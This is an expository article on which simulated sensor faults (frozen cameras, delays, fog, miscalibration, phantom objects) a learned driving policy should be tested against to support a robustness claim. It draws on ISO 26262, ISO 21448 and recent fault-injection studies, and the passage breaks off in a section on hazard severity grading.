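# Which simulated sensor faults a learned driving policy must survive to support a robustness claim

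## Learned driving policies and what a robustness claim asserts

A learned driving policy is a neural network, or a driving system built around one, that turns sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. A sensor fault is any condition that makes a sensor's output wrong, late or missing, such as mud on a lens, a laser weakened by age, or a software bug that stops a camera's picture from updating. Waiting for such faults on public roads would be slow and dangerous, so developers introduce them into simulations and record how the policy drives. Engineers call this fault injection, and developers cite the results as evidence that a policy is robust.

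A robotaxi with no human driver approaches a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h, in daylight, on a dry city street. It carries a front camera, a lidar and a radar. Forty metres before the crossing the camera freezes, and one second later a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The camera keeps sending images at the normal rate, but each one is a copy of the last good image, which shows an empty crossing. The fault is silent, meaning neither the camera nor its software reports it.

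The car covers 13.9 m each second, so it is about 26 m away when the pedestrian steps out. Braking at 7 m/s² (an assumed figure for hard braking on dry asphalt), it needs v²/2a = 13.9²/14, or about 14 m, to stop. That leaves roughly 12 m, which the car covers in 0.9 seconds. To stop short of the crossing, the car must therefore start braking within about 1.9 seconds of the freeze.

### What the sensors measure

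A camera records colour and texture at high resolution, which helps a driving system tell a pedestrian from a signpost. Light passes through a lens and a colour filter to an image sensor, and a processor inside the camera computes the picture. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that a camera gives depth only by geometric estimation and is severely degraded by glare, darkness and bad weather. Lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional point cloud by calculating distance from the time the light takes to return, or from a shift in its frequency. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, and very absorptive surfaces return few of them.

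Radar uses radio waves, typically at 77–79 GHz, to estimate an object's distance, speed and angle. It works in the dark and in most weather, though reflections between surfaces can produce "ghost" objects. Vehicles usually combine these sensors with satellite positioning and motion sensors so that one makes up for the weakness of another, which is called sensor fusion. Fusion has a drawback for silent faults because, as Possenti and colleagues point out, it can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. In the crossing scene, the lidar and radar may well return echoes from a pedestrian who is missing from the camera image. Whether the car brakes then depends on how much influence training has given each input.

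### From sensor data to driving commands

Engineers have two broad ways to build the software in between. One is a modular stack, which divides the work into stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception (finding objects and lanes), prediction of what other road users will do, planning a path, and control of the steering and brakes. Engineers can inspect what passes from one stage to the next, which makes a malfunction easier to locate. But errors in one stage also pass to the next. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner receives a list of objects without the pedestrian, and even a faultless planner will then drive on.

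An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data into driving as one task. Early systems were single small networks. ALVINN, built in 1989, took a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser laser range image, passed them through 29 hidden units, and produced a steering direction from 46 output units. The term now covers much more elaborate designs. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current systems keep internal maps, lists of objects and predictions. UniAD, an influential example, has recognisable parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but it is end-to-end because its designers organised and trained those parts around the final plan.

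Whether a driving system is modular or end-to-end affects where engineers can catch a sensor fault. In a modular stack, an engineer can compare the camera's object list with the lidar's before either reaches the planner. An end-to-end network may mix the two streams in learned features that engineers can't read as object lists, but a developer can still add a separate check on the raw data.

Many policies learn by imitating human driving. Guan and colleagues describe a known weakness of this method: once the policy departs from what the human did, it enters situations that were rare in its training data, and its errors compound. A frozen camera creates a difficult form of this problem because each image looks ordinary and only the lack of change between images is abnormal. A policy whose only input was one image at a time could not tell a frozen image from a fresh one. It would need either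 earlier images and the car's speed, or a second sensor for comparison.

### Replay, closed-loop simulation and real hardware

The easiest test to run replays a recorded drive. Suppose a human driver braked for a pedestrian at a crossing. A tester replaces the later camera images with copies of one frame and feeds the recording to the policy, which plans a path straight over the crossing. The tester measures how far that path lies from the human's. The recording then moves on to the next moment, in which the car has slowed because the human braked. The policy cannot hit anyone, whatever it outputs. Worse, the falling speed in the recording gives the policy a hint of danger that its own driving would never have produced.

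Researchers call this open-loop evaluation. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes it as inexpensive and reproducible but concludes that it cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery, which are mainly what a fault test examines. In closed-loop simulation, the policy's commands move the simulated car, so the car reaches the crossing if the policy fails to brake. The simulator then computes the next sensor data from the car's new position.

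Closed-loop results also have a weakness: they depend on how the simulator moves other road users. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from real traffic recordings, describes the trade-off. Software that controls the other road users lets them react, but their reactions may be unrealistic. DriveE2E instead moves them along recorded paths while the simulator generates the tested car's sensor inputs. This keeps their movements realistic, but they never respond to the tested car. A replayed pedestrian keeps walking in front of a robotaxi that does not slow down, whereas a real one might jump back, so the same policy could record a collision with replayed traffic and a near miss with reactive traffic.

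The outcome of a fault test can also depend on which computer runs the policy. In software-only testing, the driving software runs on ordinary computers and the tester simulates a fault by editing the data, which makes thousands of runs practical. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the software runs on the vehicle's real computer while a simulator supplies the sensor data. The introduction to ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), lists both among the ways to verify an automated vehicle and does not rank them. The choice can matter when the fault is a frozen camera, because the real computer may run a monitor that checks whether new images keep arriving with fresh time stamps. A software-only test that bypasses the camera's interface does not exercise that monitor, so it cannot show whether the monitor would have caught the freeze.

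### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish faults, errors and failures, and the distinction determines what an injected fault tests. The main source is ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Possenti and colleagues give its definitions. A fault is an abnormal condition that could make a component, or the larger system it belongs to, fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour, caused by a fault taking effect.

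The frozen camera passes through all three stages, and the sequence then repeats one level up. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), the guideline volume of ISO 26262, treats a component's failure as a fault of the "item", the larger system that performs a function for the vehicle.

| | In the camera | In the vehicle's driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A firmware bug stops the image memory from updating | The camera supplies old images |
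| Error | The image shows an empty crossing, though a pedestrian is on it | The planned path runs across an occupied crossing |
| Failure | The camera no longer delivers current images | The car does not slow for the pedestrian |

A tester who injects frozen images introduces a vehicle-level fault directly, without reproducing the firmware bug behind it. The tester then checks whether that fault causes a vehicle-level failure.

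A fault need not cause a failure. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) treats a fault as a state and a failure as an event, and notes that a system with an error may still do its job in degraded form if the error stays within some threshold. A freeze of a twentieth of a second leaves the image out of date by about 70 cm of travel, and the car will probably drive as before. FAME's *Failure* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, states that the loss of the intended behaviour can be permanent or transient. Even a failure of the whole driving system harms nobody if the crossing is empty. According to the guideline volume, a failure at this level is a hazard only if the surroundings can make it part of an accident.

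### When nothing has broken

The car would also drive on if the camera worked as its maker specified but glare from a low sun behind the crossing hid the pedestrian. ISO 26262 would not cover this case, because no component is in an abnormal condition, so there is no fault, and the standard excludes a system's nominal performance from its scope.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this case. Its central term is functional insufficiency, which means a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology, such as a camera's limited range of brightness. A triggering condition, here the low sun, activates the insufficiency. The affected component then produces a wrong output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives missed objects and ghost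 objects as examples of such outputs.

ISO 21448 expressly excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers, so on paper the two standards have clearly separate scopes. Secondary accounts sometimes describe this boundary less clearly. For example, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes ISO 21448 as encompassing software and hardware failures, which the standard's statement of scope does not support.

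A learned policy makes the line between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 harder to draw. The bug that froze the camera belongs to ISO 26262, but the policy's readiness to drive on a stale image when the lidar contradicts it seems to belong to ISO 21448. That standard lists "lack of robustness" to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazardous behaviour in systems free of ISO 26262 faults, and describes such causes as particularly relevant to machine learning. It also notes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but keeps the two apart because they call for different measures. The most natural reading is that the crossing scene falls under both standards, ISO 26262 for the camera and ISO 21448 for the policy's response, so a developer who works through only one will miss part of the problem.

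The second half deserves attention for practical reasons. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, cite an assessment by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki in which about 40% of ISO 26262's software safety methods did not apply to machine-learned models. *The Safety Shell* (2023) reports that, in supervised road tests, faults accounted for 14% of the disengagements studied and functional insufficiencies for 69%. Those data are several years old and measure how often each cause occurred, not how much harm it could do. Still, they suggest that testing only for faults would leave out the more common cause of disengagements.

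For this reason, perception researchers such as Possenti and colleagues use "fault" broadly, to include fog and glare as well as broken hardware. This broad sense suits a robustness claim because a policy has to drive on whatever data it receives, regardless of which standard governs the cause.

### The claim and its premises

A robustness claim that anyone could check has five blanks to fill:

*Policy P meets criterion C in conditions D under faults F up to intensity I.*

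P is a particular version of the policy. C is the pass criterion, the measurable condition that a run must meet. D is usually some part of the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to drive. F is the set of faults, and I is their strength, such as the length of a freeze or the share of images lost. For the robotaxi, the claim might be that version 7 of the policy stops short of an occupied crossing, on dry city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h, while the front camera silently repeats its last image for at most 1.5 seconds.

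Without its last five words, the claim means very little. One developer might freeze the camera for a tenth of a second and another for three seconds. In the first test, the picture is live again long before the pedestrian moves, so any policy that brakes for a visible pedestrian passes. In the second, the car would reach the crossing after 2.9 seconds, while the camera is still frozen, so the policy passes only if it detects the freeze or brakes on the evidence of lidar and radar. Both developers could truthfully write that their policy "is robust to a frozen front camera", and a reader could not tell which test they ran. Leaving C unspecified causes a similar problem. If "survived" means only that the software kept running, a policy that drives the car through the crossing at full speed counts as having survived.

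Filling in the blanks makes the claim definite, but it could still be false. A developer who uses simulated runs to support a claim about a car on the road relies on four premises.

1. **The simulated faults resemble real ones.** If a real freeze also delays the time stamps or disturbs other data on the same cable, the simulated runs tested a fault that this camera does not have.
2. **The chosen faults cover the dangerous ones.** A policy may pass every frozen-camera run and fail when the image arrives half a second late. ISO 21448 distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones, and a developer can write only the known ones into a list.
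3. **The policy met a stated criterion.** The developer has to fix the criterion before looking at the results, and it has to track what matters to the pedestrian. A small average deviation from a human driver's path does not.
4. **The result would hold on repetition, and for the version on the road.** One pass may be luck if the policy or the simulator varies between runs. And if the developer retrains the policy after the test, the evidence concerns a policy that no longer drives the car.

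The argument needs all four premises, so strong support for one cannot make up for weak support for another. Ten thousand flawless runs support the fourth premise, but they add nothing to the first if the simulated freeze is unlike a real one. Someone who is 90% confident of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% confident that all four hold.

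## Sensor faults and how simulation reproduces them

The first of the four premises is that simulated faults resemble real ones. How closely they do depends a good deal on the fault. A program can repeat a camera's last image as exactly as a broken camera would, but a raindrop on the lens is harder to simulate because it bends light from elsewhere in the scene. Judging the premise requires knowing what goes wrong in real sensors and how a simulator changes the data to imitate it.

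### Five origins

Possenti and colleagues sort the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by root cause. Hardware faults are damage and wear inside the sensor, such as dead pixels, a laser diode that has lost power, or a radar amplifier with too little gain. Environmental faults come from outside the sensor and include fog, mud on the protective window, glare, and pulses from another car's lidar. In a calibration fault, the sensor still works, but the parameters that relate its data to the car are wrong. For example, a jolt can turn a camera by two degrees while the software still uses the old angle. Software faults arise in the sensor's firmware and drivers, before the data reaches any neural network, and include lost packets, wrong time stamps and crashed drivers.

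The fifth group, which Possenti and colleagues call "synergistic", combines causes. In one of their examples, a cracked lens lets in moisture, and the crack and the condensation both scatter light. They derived these combinations by pairing faults from the other groups, so the list contains plausible faults rather than recorded ones.

Many of the camera entries come from Secci and Ceccarelli's 2020 failure analysis of colour cameras for automated driving. They examined how each part of the camera could fail and how that would affect the picture. A lens can crack or mist over, the colour filter can give false colours, the image sensor can produce bands across the picture, and the processor can leave noise in it.

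Secci and Ceccarelli also injected such failures into a driving system. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, object that the system drove by camera alone, so no lidar could make up for the loss, and that some of the dangerous behaviour might have occurred without any fault. The second objection applies to fault tests in general, and the remedy is to run each scenario both with and without the fault.

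Tian and colleagues divide faults more coarsely, into active ones (damage to the sensor) and passive ones (interference from the surroundings). Of their 16 camera fault models, seven are active and nine are passive. The two schemes classify some similar faults differently. Tian and colleagues count dirt inside the camera body and misalignment caused by a bumpy road as active faults, whereas Possenti and colleagues list dust on the image sensor as an environmental fault and misalignment as a calibration fault.

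### A toolkit of 94 routines

Possenti and colleagues turned their taxonomy into an open-source toolkit. Each of its 94 routines alters recorded sensor data to imitate the symptoms of a fault.

| Origin | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 15 | 8 | 3 | 26 |
| Environment | 13 | 10 | 11 | 34 |
| Calibration | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Software | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Combinations | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
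| Total | 41 | 27 | 26 | 94 |

These counts partly reflect what researchers have studied. Radar has only three hardware routines. A radar without moving parts is simpler than a lidar, but Possenti and colleagues also note that its hardware faults are less well documented. A developer who reported that a policy passed 85 of the 94 routines would therefore tell readers very little, because the nine failures could all be faults that a robotaxi meets every week.

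Routines with a graded effect have four intensity levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. A tester schedules each fault in bursts of consecutive frames and can make slow faults, such as a fading laser, worsen from mild to extreme. Some random patterns, such as a crack in a lens, stay fixed throughout a burst, while others change with every frame. The program logs the fault, its intensity and the random seeds for each frame so that another team can regenerate the same corrupted data.

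Where a random pattern falls can matter as much as its intensity. For three of their lidar illustrations, Possenti and colleagues tried 100 seeds and chose the one that hid the most distant points. They disclose this choice, which they made so that the effect would be visible in print. Depending on where it falls, a patch of mud of a given size may be almost harmless or may cover a pedestrian, so a single run at "severe" samples only one of the possible outcomes.

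The toolkit also places at most one fault in each frame (a combination counts as one) and processes the three sensors separately. Real fog affects the camera and the lidar at the same time, so a tester simulating fog has to add matching fog to both. Otherwise, when fog blocks the camera, the policy can still drive using a clear lidar view that it would not have in real fog.

### What the policy receives

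An engineer who has to repair a sensor needs to know where a fault came from. The policy receives only data, and different origins can produce the same data. In the toolkit, a camera repeats its last healthy image after a driver crash, a lidar repeats its last point cloud when its electronics freeze, and a radar repeats its last scan when its processor falls behind. Possenti and colleagues file the lidar case under hardware and the other two under software. (Their name for the camera case is "silent failure", a narrower term than "silent fault".)

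Grouping faults by the data that reaches the policy is more useful for a robustness claim. In the table, x(t) is the data a healthy sensor would deliver at time t, and y(t) is the data the policy receives.

| Data received | Fault model | One physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | y(t) = nothing, or all zeros | Vibration loosens a lidar's power connector |
| Frozen | y(t) = x(t₀) for every t after t₀ | A camera driver crashes and the last image stays in memory |
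| Delayed | y(t) = x(t − d) | A radar's processor is overloaded |
| Displaced | Each point p moves to Rp + s | A jolt turns and shifts the sensor on its mount |
| Corrupted | Each lidar echo I becomes I·e^(−2σr) | Fog scatters the laser pulse on its way out and back |
| Invented | y(t) = x(t) plus objects that do not exist | A radar echo bounces off a wall and arrives late |

Sensor data can be partly lost, as when one camera routine removes the lower half of the image, where the road is. Total loss is usually the easiest fault for software to detect, but a check that only counts messages may miss an empty point cloud that arrives on schedule.

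The formula doesn't define a freeze precisely enough. If the simulator repeats the old image with its old time stamp, a monitor that checks for fresh stamps catches the fault at once. The robotaxi's fault is silent, so the simulator has to give each repeated image a new time stamp to reproduce it.

With a delay, unlike a freeze, the pedestrian does eventually appear. The toolkit delays data by 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames, depending on intensity. For a camera at 10 images per second, 8 frames are 0.8 seconds. If the robotaxi's camera ran that late, the pedestrian who steps out at 1.0 seconds would first appear in the images at 1.8 seconds. The car must start braking by about 1.9 seconds, so it would have only about 0.1 seconds to respond. The radar in the same dataset scans four times a second, so the "extreme" delay of 8 frames is 2.0 seconds, and the pedestrian would appear after the car had reached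 the crossing. The same intensity label can therefore mean very different delays, depending on the sensor's frame rate.

In the formula for displaced data, R is a rotation and s is a shift. A small rotation causes larger position errors at long range. If the camera has turned by 2°, a pedestrian 26 m ahead appears 26 × tan 2°, or about 0.9 m, to one side, which can make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the road, or the reverse. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran 100 trials at each of several camera angles in *ADDT*, a simulation framework for automated driving. Errors in the estimated positions of objects grew with the angle, and at any given angle they were larger for distant objects.

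Corrupted data is the largest and least tidy group of sensor faults. The lidar fog formula is based on the Beer–Lambert law, under which light fades exponentially with distance. An echo from an object at distance r keeps a fraction exp(−2σr) of its clear-air strength, where σ measures how thick the fog is and the factor of two accounts for the pulse travelling out and back. The visibility V, the distance at which contrast falls to 2%, is −ln(0.02)/σ ≈ 3.912/σ. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, σ is 0.078 per metre, and an echo from a pedestrian 26 m away keeps only about 1.7% of its clear-air strength.

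The toolkit's fog routine weakens the echoes in this way and deletes all points beyond V, so the pedestrian's points become fainter but stay in the cloud. A policy that used only the positions of points would detect the pedestrian as well as on a clear day, whereas a real lidar might not register such a weak echo. Possenti and colleagues use the visibility relation to set the fault's intensity and say that it does not model the lidar's detection range.

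To simulate rain on a camera lens, Tian and colleagues draw tilted streaks across the picture and change each pixel under a streak from I to t·I + (1 − t)·N. Here t is a random transparency and N is random noise, which stands in for the distortion from refraction. With t = 0.7, the pixel keeps 70% of its original value. A real drop acts as a small lens and puts a distorted view of the scene into those pixels. It is an open question whether a policy reacts to noise as it would to a distorted view.

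Most faults make the robotaxi less likely to brake, but invented data can make it brake for objects that don't exist. At the crossing, a ghost pedestrian would make it brake where it should brake anyway. On an open road, braking for the same ghost could cause a rear-end collision. A tester who injects invented objects only in scenes where braking is correct will therefore learn nothing when the policy passes.

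A fault can also move from one group to another. Fog corrupts data at first and causes missing data as it thickens, and an overloaded processor may freeze briefly and then deliver everything late.

### Where to inject a fault

A simulator can alter the raw signal inside the sensor, the sensor's output to the car, or the list of objects that perception software makes from that output. Each choice leaves part of the real sensing and perception process untested.

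Injecting faults into the raw signal is the most faithful method, because the faults then pass through the sensor's own processing. For example, a camera's processor fills in colours from neighbouring pixels, so it may smear a dead pixel over several others, and its noise reduction may then remove it. To simulate this, a tester needs the maker's processing software, which is usually proprietary. The tester also has to rely on the simulated light that falls on the pixels being accurate. This method misses faults that arise later, such as a crash in the driver software that delivers the finished images.

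The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues alters the sensor's output: finished colour images, lidar point clouds, and radar maps of echo strength by distance and direction. They chose this level so that the routines would work on public datasets without proprietary firmware, but it means the simulated faults bypass the camera's processor. A dead pixel painted onto a finished image is a sharp black dot, but a real camera's processor might alter it before the policy receives the image. The researchers therefore describe their routines as imitations of observable symptoms, not physical simulations. The radar maps also contain no speed measurements, so the 26 radar routines cannot make a stationary object appear to move. Possenti and colleagues leave radars that measure speed to future work.

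Injecting faults into the object list takes the least computation because the simulator doesn't have to render images. The tester deletes the pedestrian from the list and watches what the planner does. In the crossing scene, however, a frozen camera removes the pedestrian from the list only if the lidar and radar don't add the pedestrian back. The test can therefore show what the car does after perception fails, but not whether a frozen camera makes it fail. This method also suits modular stacks better than end-to-end policies, which may have no object list.

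### Hallucination injection

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment of this kind, described in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. They use "hallucination" to mean a false perception that reaches the control software, whatever its cause. Their program alters the position data for other vehicles just before the controller receives it.

The simulated car must cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approach along that street at up to 54 km/h. The controller predicts when the junction will be free and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in a gap. Each run ends when the car gets across, collides, or stops for good because it finds no gap.

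The hallucination program can hide one of the approaching vehicles, blank out a wedge 40° to 60° wide, or add a vehicle that is not there. It can also rotate all positions by 5° to 25°, multiply all distances by a random factor between 0 and 2 that stays fixed for the run, or delay the data. Nascimento and colleagues compared 9,661 runs with the program on against 8,695 with it off. Both sets of runs included ordinary sensor noise.

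With the program on, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high. The baseline odds were about 0.01, so collisions rose from roughly one run in a hundred to three or four. The types differed widely:

| Hallucination | Collision odds relative to baseline | 95% confidence interval | Change in average minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vehicle | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 | −1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 | −1.85 m |
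| Rotated positions | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 | −1.72 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 | −1.60 m |
| Delay | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 | −1.11 m |
| Scaled distances | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 | −1.52 m |

Effects vary widely around these averages within each fault type. Rotating positions by 25° to the right raised the collision odds about sevenfold, while no rotation to the left changed them significantly. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the junction, including the direction of the crossing traffic. A delay of about 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but one of about 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. When the program hid the third vehicle in the line or inserted a false one there, the odds fell to a quarter of the baseline. The danger of a fault type therefore depends on the scene and the fault's intensity, and a ranking from one junction may not hold at another.

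The distance figures look less reliable than the collision figures. For permanent hallucinations, the program decides once, at the start of each run, whether to activate the fault, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. Each setting had about the same number of runs, so only about 18% of the runs contained a hallucination. Even if the minimum distance to another vehicle had been zero in all of those, the average would have fallen by only 1.57 m from its baseline of 8.62 m, but Nascimento and colleagues report a fall of 1.73 m. Something besides the hallucinations probably differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps the timing of the control loop with the program switched on. The collision odds are closer to what one would expect, with no significant change at probabilities of 1% and 5% and a rise to 8.5 times the baseline at 50%.

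The collision odds also understate the effect of a hallucination when one occurs, because many runs in the "on" group had none. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the fault was active, which would be sensible for any fault test.

The controller follows fixed rules, so these results don't measure a learned policy. The researchers chose it because its decisions are easy to trace. They argue that the same method would work with learned systems, and it probably would for those that accept a list of objects, but the odds would be different.

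### Borderline cases

It is easy to tell when a sensor's output is late or missing, but judging whether it is wrong requires a reference to compare it with, and choosing that reference is less straightforward than it seems.

Mud on a lens easily fits the definition of a sensor fault, because the image no longer shows what is in front of the car. The only doubt is which standard applies. Possenti and colleagues treat dirt on the protective window as an environmental matter, which ISO 21448 covers. ISO 26262 applies to dust that enters a lidar through a deteriorated seal, because that is a hardware fault.

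A camera image taken in fog shows the fog accurately and is wrong only when compared with the objects on the road. The policy's task requires that comparison, but using it to define sensor faults makes the definition too broad. A healthy camera on an unlit street at night produces a correct, almost black image in which a pedestrian is invisible, so if fog is a fault, darkness seems to be one too. Possenti and colleagues already accept a similar case for lidar, as they list dark surfaces that reflect too little laser light. By the same reasoning, a parked van that hides the pedestrian would be a sensor fault, which is absurd.

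The standard of comparison can be what the same sensor would deliver, when clean and working properly, under the conditions D that the robustness claim names. If D includes unlit streets, darkness is normal driving, and the policy has to cope with it even without an injected fault. If D is limited to daylight, as in the robotaxi's claim, darkness is outside the claim unless the developer lists it among the faults F. The same goes for fog. Any condition that the car will meet should be included in either D or F, but it matters little which. The van belongs in D as part of the traffic scene.

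A deliberate attack also counts as a sensor fault only if it makes the sensor's output wrong. Firing laser pulses at a lidar to create false points does this, but putting a sticker on a stop sign does not, because the camera shows the sticker accurately and the policy misreads the sign. Nascimento and colleagues point out that attacks can produce the same errors as other causes, namely false, missing or misplaced objects. A tester can therefore reuse the same fault models for attacks. However, a random sensor freeze seldom coincides with a pedestrian stepping out, whereas an attacker can wait for that moment, so the tester cannot dismiss an attack by arguing that the coincidence is rare.

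### How closely simulated faults match real ones

Frozen, delayed and missing data are the easiest faults to reproduce, because a program can do to the data exactly what the broken component does. The simulation may still get the time stamps or the noise wrong. Noise matters because two live images from a real camera always differ slightly, even when nothing moves, so a monitor can detect a freeze by looking for identical images. In a simulator that renders images without noise, that monitor would falsely report a freeze whenever the scene stood still. A developer might then switch it off for the tests, and the simulated car would lack a protection that the real one has.

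The match is much less certain for rain, fog, dirt and damaged components. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated their four intensity levels for any of the three sensors against measurements of damaged sensors, and they leave a comparison with real bad-weather recordings to future work. Some routines use a physical formula. For example, if a fraction f of a radar's antenna elements fails, the signal drops by −20 log₁₀(1 − f) decibels, which is 6 decibels when half of them fail. But the formula doesn't show how many elements fail in practice, and the other presets are heuristic. Possenti and colleagues conclude that results from the toolkit are evidence of how sensitive a system is, not quantitative safety figures. A developer could fairly use it to find out that a policy depends heavily on its camera, but not to claim that the policy "survives severe rain", because nobody has established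 which real rain the "severe" setting corresponds to.

The missing comparison is feasible because Boreas, the dataset on which Possenti and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit, contains real rain and snow. A researcher could add synthetic snow to a clear recording and check whether a detector then misses the same kinds of objects, at the same distances, as it does in real snow. This would be a better test of the synthetic snow than judging whether it looks real, since images that look alike to a person may affect a neural network differently.

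Tian and colleagues tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in simulation with injected camera and lidar faults and found safety violations. They then staged faults on a physical car running Apollo and reproduced more than 60% of those violations. This is useful evidence that such violations are not just products of the simulator.

The 60% figure supports a robustness claim less well than it may seem to, because it is the share of simulated failures that proved real. A developer who claims robustness relies on simulated passes, and needs to know how many of those would have been failures on the road. That rate can be quite different. If a simulator's fog is too thin, every failure it produces could be real, yet it could still pass a policy that would fail in real fog.

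Yu and colleagues compared how long driving software took to process simulated scenes and scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. This comparison covers computing delays, not sensor faults. The two distributions of delay had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1, where zero means the distributions are identical. Two bell curves of equal width have a divergence of 0.1 (in natural-logarithm units) when their centres are about 0.45 standard deviations apart.

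That is a close match for ordinary traffic. But the delay grew with the number of objects in view, and it exceeded Yu and colleagues' 100-millisecond safety limit only when a scene held more than 40. The real recordings had no scenes that crowded, so they support the simulation only for delays within the limit, and it extrapolates beyond that.

This dependence on the scene is a reason to test some faults on the vehicle's real computer. In software-only testing, the simulator often pauses until the policy has finished computing, which hides the effect of slow computation. Hardware-in-the-loop testing keeps the clock running, so slow computation delays braking. It can also expose interactions that a fixed delay d does not capture. For example, if the tester injects lidar noise that fills the scene with false objects, the computer may have more to process, causing a second fault by delaying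 the camera's data.

Even a delay that the tester sets by hand can depend on the computer's speed. Nascimento and colleagues set delays of 20 or 40 control-loop cycles, and each cycle averaged 14.5 milliseconds on their laptop. On a computer twice as fast, the 40-cycle delay would last about 0.29 seconds instead of 0.58. In their experiment, a 0.29-second delay did not significantly raise the odds of a collision.

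## Grading the severity of a hazard and the strength of a fault

Engineers use "severity" to mean two things. In ISO 26262, it means harm severity, or how badly a crash could injure people. In fault-injection toolkits such as the one by Possenti and colleagues, "severe" describes fault intensity, or how strong the injected fault is. The two vary independently. A camera blackout lasting a minute is an intense fault, but it harms nobody if the car is parked. A freeze of under a second is a much weaker fault, but at 50 km/h it can cause a fatal collision with a pedestrian. A claim that a policy "survived severe faults" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies which of the two was graded.

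### Hazard analysis and risk assessment

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), grades harm through a procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment. Part 3 lists the steps in order: defining the item, identifying hazards in the situations where it operates, classifying the resulting events, setting safety goals, and verifying the analysis.

For the robotaxi, the item is the driving system, from the sensors to the brake commands. The engineers ask how each of its functions could go wrong, often using a short list of guide words. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), which concerns driverless vehicles in a depot, uses "loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent", and identifies eight hazards. Engineers who apply the same words to braking for pedestrians get four failures: the car doesn't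 brake, brakes too hard, brakes too gently, or brakes on and off.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed a system that drives itself in motorway traffic jams but can ask the driver to take over. When they assess a hazard, they consider only what the vehicle does wrong, whatever the cause. They leave out rain, for example, because it makes a failure to brake more likely but doesn't change what the failure leads to. Engineers later use fault trees and similar methods to trace the hazard back to particular sensors, such as the camera.

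Next, the engineers pair each hazard with a situation to form a hazardous event, such as "the car does not slow for a pedestrian on a crossing, at 50 km/h on a city street". They rate each event on three scales.

| Class | Harm severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
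| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal ones | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Exposure (E) is the probability of being in the situation, here a city street with a pedestrian on the crossing. It does not depend on how often the camera freezes, so E would be the same even if the camera froze only once in ten years.

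The three classes together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard's table is equivalent to adding S, E and C, provided none of them is zero. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the most demanding grade. A sum of 6 or less gives QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality procedures are enough. The engineers then write a safety goal for the event, such as "the car shall not drive into an occupied crossing", and assign the ASIL to that goal.

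### Rating the crossing

A pedestrian hit by a car at 50 km/h may well die, so harm severity is S3. The depot analysis treats even a 25 mph (40 km/h) impact as potentially life-threatening. A robotaxi spends its operating time on city streets, which suggests an exposure of E4. Nobody on board can brake, which suggests a controllability of C3. The sum is 10, so the safety goal gets ASIL D.

A simple rule of thumb gives the same severity (S) and exposure (E) ratings. *SAFARI* (2026), an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, uses this rule as a baseline. It assigns S3 whenever the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist and starts from E4 on any urban road or highway. The baseline did better than 12 of 18 language-model configurations on severity and 13 of 18 on controllability, but worse than all 18 on exposure. The E4 rating is therefore more doubtful than the S3 rating.

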